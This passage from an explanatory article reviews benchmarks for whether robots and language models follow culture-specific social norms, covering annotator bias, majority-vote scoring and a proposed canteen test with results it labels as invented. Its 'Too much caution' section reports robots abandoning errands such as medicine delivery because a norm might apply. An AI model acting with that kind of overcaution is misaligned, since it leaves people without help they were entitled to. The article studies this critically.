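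The remedies differ too. A database of norms or a written list of house rules can supply local knowledge, but it does little to help a robot that doesn't connect the rules with what it sees. Such a robot might do better if its software first had it answer a few fixed questions about the scene, such as who is waiting, who is talking to whom and whose things are on the table. The results with scene descriptions suggest this could help, provided the robot answers correctly.

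A robot that scores well when it is told the rules may still behave badly when it isn't. Before using a robot in a hospital, for example, an operator could test it on ordinary errands that take it past a line of people or a private room, without mentioning the norms in the instructions.

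## What do the benchmarks leave out?

No current benchmark tests whether an embodied agent can enter an unfamiliar place, work out a real local norm from what people there do, and follow it while running an errand. Some benchmarks cover several countries but test only the agent's judgment. In others the agent can act, but it faces a single set of norms or is told the rules. Most benchmarks also reduce each norm to one correct answer, which hides how much the norm matters and how many local people disagree with it.

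### What each test covers

| Benchmark | Do norms vary by place? | How does the agent get the norm? | Acts or judges? | Do people react? | Who supplied the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia | No | Infers it from a video | Judges | No | AI drafts, checked by two Americans |
| SNIC | No | Infers it or reads it in a list | Judges | No | Most common choice in a survey |
| NormViz | Yes, 16 countries | Is told the country, not the norm | Judges | No | Majority of three local people |
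| NormAct | No | Infers it, or is told in some trials | Acts | None described | The researchers' rules for each task |
| *LUDIUS* | No, one family's customs | Is told the house rules | Acts | Yes, simulated residents | AI drafts, checked by reviewers |
| NormGym | Yes, between invented communities | Has to find it out | Acts | Yes, with a red X | The rule programmed into each community |

NormGym comes closest to the missing test, but its norms are arbitrary.

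The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. Zhao and colleagues write that the norms in NormAct are not culturally universal and that some, such as using a crosswalk, overlap with formal regulations. The customs in *LUDIUS* come from one family, and its developers caution that changing the stated rules doesn't show that a robot would adapt to other households or cultures.

Yerukola and colleagues name the country in every prompt. They use still images, which can't show the order of events, so a photograph of a man standing third in line looks the same whether he waited or cut in. They also dropped norms that are hard to see, such as the custom that a bride's family gives a tea set, because a picture can't show which family gave it. Norms about who does what to whom are therefore probably underrepresented. EgoNormia uses video but leaves out the sound, so a model can't detect whether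 someone is speaking too loudly.

### Who decides what is correct?

All of EgoNormia's videos come from *Ego4D* (2021), a collection of first-person recordings filmed in places including Atlanta, Bloomington, the Twin Cities and Singapore. If a clip were filmed in Singapore, the American annotators would still decide the right answer. Rezaei and colleagues warn that norms differ between cultures and that their benchmark may be biased.

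The researchers recruited annotators online and gave 350 people a screening test, which a third passed. One requirement was identifying the best action. This excludes careless annotators, but it may also exclude careful ones who disagree with the researchers about what is best. When two annotators disagreed about a question, the researchers resolved the disagreement or dropped the question. The human score of 92.4 percent therefore applies to the questions that remained, and people may agree less about everyday norms in general.

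NormViz is better in this respect because local people labeled the images. But it had only 212 annotators for 16 countries, or about 13 per country, and three of them judged each pair. Yerukola and colleagues kept a pair only if a majority agreed on the labels and it passed several other checks. They rejected most candidates, some only because the images were poor, so it is unclear how many contested norms they lost.

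Majority voting also makes a contested norm look settled. Suppose 60 percent of people in a town object to a robot playing announcements in a lobby and 40 percent don't mind. The chance that most of a panel of three object is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

Two separate panels would give opposite answers about 46 percent of the time. If the first panel objects, the benchmark records the announcement as wrong, just as it would if 95 percent of the town objected. A model would get no credit for correctly predicting that the town was divided.

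Researchers could instead record how many people hold each view. Charness, Dimant and colleagues, in *Experimental methods*, review several ways to measure norms, including "distributional" approaches. If 40 percent of people accept an announcement, it could then earn 0.4 points instead of 0 or 1. Scoring this way requires more annotators. With 13 randomly chosen people, an estimate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, and with 100 it is still about 10. Even an exact percentage wouldn't show whether the people who object are the ones the behavior affects most.

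### What a pass or a fail hides

Two robots that each break a norm in 5 of 100 errands can both score 95 percent for compliance, even if one stands slightly too close to people and the other reads patients' names aloud. A hospital should strongly prefer the first. A benchmark could weight each violation by how strongly local people disapprove of it, but the weights would have to differ between tight and loose cultures.

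The tests also rarely put people with different norms in the same room. In a hotel lobby, some guests may expect a greeting and others may prefer silence, so a robot can't satisfy everyone. This would probably be hard for models. Every leading model tested on *LUDIUS* scored lowest in the edition with competing interests, where success ranged from 13 to 77 percent. The residents in that edition wanted different things, but didn't necessarily follow different norms.

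Answer keys also go out of date, as the changes in ratings of flirting and in preferred distances suggest. Benchmark developers should therefore date their labels and collect some of them again every few years. Benchmarks can also leave out the effects of a robot's earlier mistakes. Each episode of *LUDIUS* starts with a history in which the robot has done everything right, so it never has to deal with a resident it offended the day before.

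Most of the answers also describe what a person should do. In EgoNormia, the model chooses the next action for the person wearing the camera. The prompt for describing the videos even includes an instruction to ignore robotic features and treat the scene as if a human were acting. Rezaei and colleagues wrote 11 questions about videos from a robot's viewpoint, and people answered 8 correctly, but 11 questions are too few to show where norms for robots differ from norms for people. A model could learn from EgoNormia how a considerate hiker behaves without learning whether people expect a robot to let them into the elevator first.

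### Too much caution

A robot that gives up whenever a norm might apply also causes harm, for example by failing to bring someone their medicine. NormAct can detect some of these failures because it scores the goal and the norm separately. The models followed the norm but failed at the errand in 4.4 percent of trials without a reminder, and in 13.2 percent when they were told the rule. For Gemini 3 Pro, such failures also rose from 4.2 to 20.9 percent when its hints came from a model that couldn't see the scene.

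Every scene in NormAct contains a relevant norm, so the test can't detect when a robot acts on a norm that doesn't apply, such as lining up behind three people who are only reading a poster. NormViz includes neutral behavior, so it penalizes false alarms, but only in a model's judgments, not in a robot's actions. A test for robots needs scenes like the poster example, where waiting is a mistake.

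### Evaluating behavior in its context

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, set out eight principles for robots that move among people. Seven are goals:

- safety
- comfort
- legibility, which means making its intentions easy to read
- politeness
- social competency, which includes following conventions such as the local passing side
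- understanding what others are doing
- proactivity, which means taking the initiative to prevent or end a standoff

The eighth principle, contextual appropriateness, determines how much each goal matters in a given situation. A hospital robot rushing a drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering mail. The context includes the local culture, people's abilities, the shape and use of the space, the robot's task, and whether the people nearby are together. According to *SocRATES* (2024), a paper on testing robot navigation, most evaluations cover safety and comfort but often overlook contextual appropriateness because it is hard to quantify.

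Francis and colleagues want researchers to describe the intended context, including the culture, and to report the settings behind each measure, which would make it clearer where a result holds. For example, one common measure of personal space uses a threshold of half a meter. A robot could pass at that threshold and still come too close where people expect more room. Francis and colleagues also discourage excessive caution through their principle of proactivity and the measures they recommend for stalled time and for trips that run out of time.

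The choice of participants also matters. Researchers at a symposium reported that robots with a good record around their developers had later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. A test in a robotics laboratory could overrate a robot's manners for the same reason. Francis and colleagues say that asking the people who meet a robot is the best way to measure its social performance, but that it is expensive and the ratings depend on culture. They advise researchers to take culture into account, but their framework doesn't include data on what people in each place want.

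### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A robot that stops behind a line of people may appear to be waiting its turn when someone is only blocking its path, and then drive to the counter as soon as a gap opens. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) try to detect such lucky successes in language models by asking for reasons. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between "thin" description, which records what someone did, and "thick" description, which interprets what it meant. In their thin tests, a model only judges whether behavior is acceptable. In the thick tests, it also explains its answer, and GPT-5 scores the explanation from 0 to 1. The table shows the range of scores for ten models.

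| Measure | What the explanation has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Give the subgroup's norm instead of a general one | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Explain what a symbol means locally | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Specificity is the most useful addition because the other benchmarks largely ignore variation within countries. Vo and Koyejo built SpecNorm to measure it, using 3,766 scenarios from 145 countries that mention details such as a person's ethnicity, religion or region. However, only 13 percent of the scenarios mention a region, and a model that always answered "acceptable" would be right 65 percent of the time.

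Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence, but their results are mixed. Although models usually got more individual answers right in the thin tests, they averaged higher in the thick tests (0.74 compared with 0.67) when acceptable and unacceptable behavior counted equally. The weak explanations are better evidence that a model can answer correctly despite poor understanding. The four measures can't be compared directly because each uses a different set of questions.

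These tests use only text and name the country or cultural group. A robot's developers could adapt them by asking the robot after each errand why it stopped where it did. Its answer might not describe what made it stop, especially if a separate planner controls the wheels. The developers should therefore also check whether the robot still waits when a gap opens.

### A test with opposite norms and no country named

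A better test would give a robot the same job in places that look alike but have opposite norms. Suppose it has to carry trays down a corridor to waiting customers in a simulated canteen. The test could work as follows:

1. The developers build four versions of the canteen. People keep left or right, and they serve customers by arrival or by age, in every combination. The robot therefore can't infer one norm from the other.
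2. Nothing else differs between the versions. The developers name no country, remove signs and recognizable speech, and assign faces and clothes at random.
3. The robot watches for a few minutes and then runs 20 errands. People react as they might in real life, for example by stepping aside, staring, complaining or saying nothing.
4. In some runs, the norm changes halfway through without an announcement. Other runs include harmless situations that only look as if a norm applies, such as the people reading a poster.

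The developers would score how many errands the robot completes, how well it follows the norms, and how many errands it runs before it adapts. The table shows invented results only for the corridor.

| Robot | Errands completed | Compliance where people keep right | Compliance where people keep left | Errands before it adapts to keeping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps right | 100% | 100% | 0% | Never adapts |
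| Waits until the corridor is empty | 30% | 100% | 100% | Never has to pass anyone |
| Starts on the right, then learns | 100% | 100% | 85% | 3 |

A robot that always keeps right would average 50 percent for compliance across one place where people keep right and another where they keep left. That average hides that the robot is wrong every time in the second place. Developers should therefore report the lowest score for any place as well as the average. They should also count the violations a robot commits while it is learning.

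The test would be expensive. Four versions of ten canteens, with 20 errands each, would mean 800 errands per model, compared with 550 scenes in NormAct, and each errand could require many calls to the model. The developers would also need local people to confirm that the norms are real. Pedestrian data support the difference in which side people pass on, but the evidence on serving elders first is largely anecdotal.

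Simulated people could easily become stereotypes. If a language model controlled the crowd, it might reproduce the errors that models make about national differences, and the robot would then learn those errors. A crowd in which everyone obeys the norm would also be unrealistic. Developers could base the crowd's walking on recordings such as those in ACME, including people who keep to the "wrong" side, but recorded pedestrians don't react to a robot. Local reviewers could check the simulated reactions to the robot, though they may disagree too.

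Hiding the country also removes information that a real robot would have. The developers could rerun the test with the location supplied, using norms that people there actually follow, to see whether knowing the location helps the robot or leads it to rely on a stereotype.

Researchers would then need to check some of the results in real buildings. Francis and colleagues note that large field studies are costly and potentially dangerous, and that nobody can repeat an encounter exactly. A robot that is still learning would also inconvenience people who never agreed to help train it. Which side to pass on would be a sensible norm to test first, with volunteers in one corridor in Germany and one in Japan, because most mistakes would only make someone step aside.
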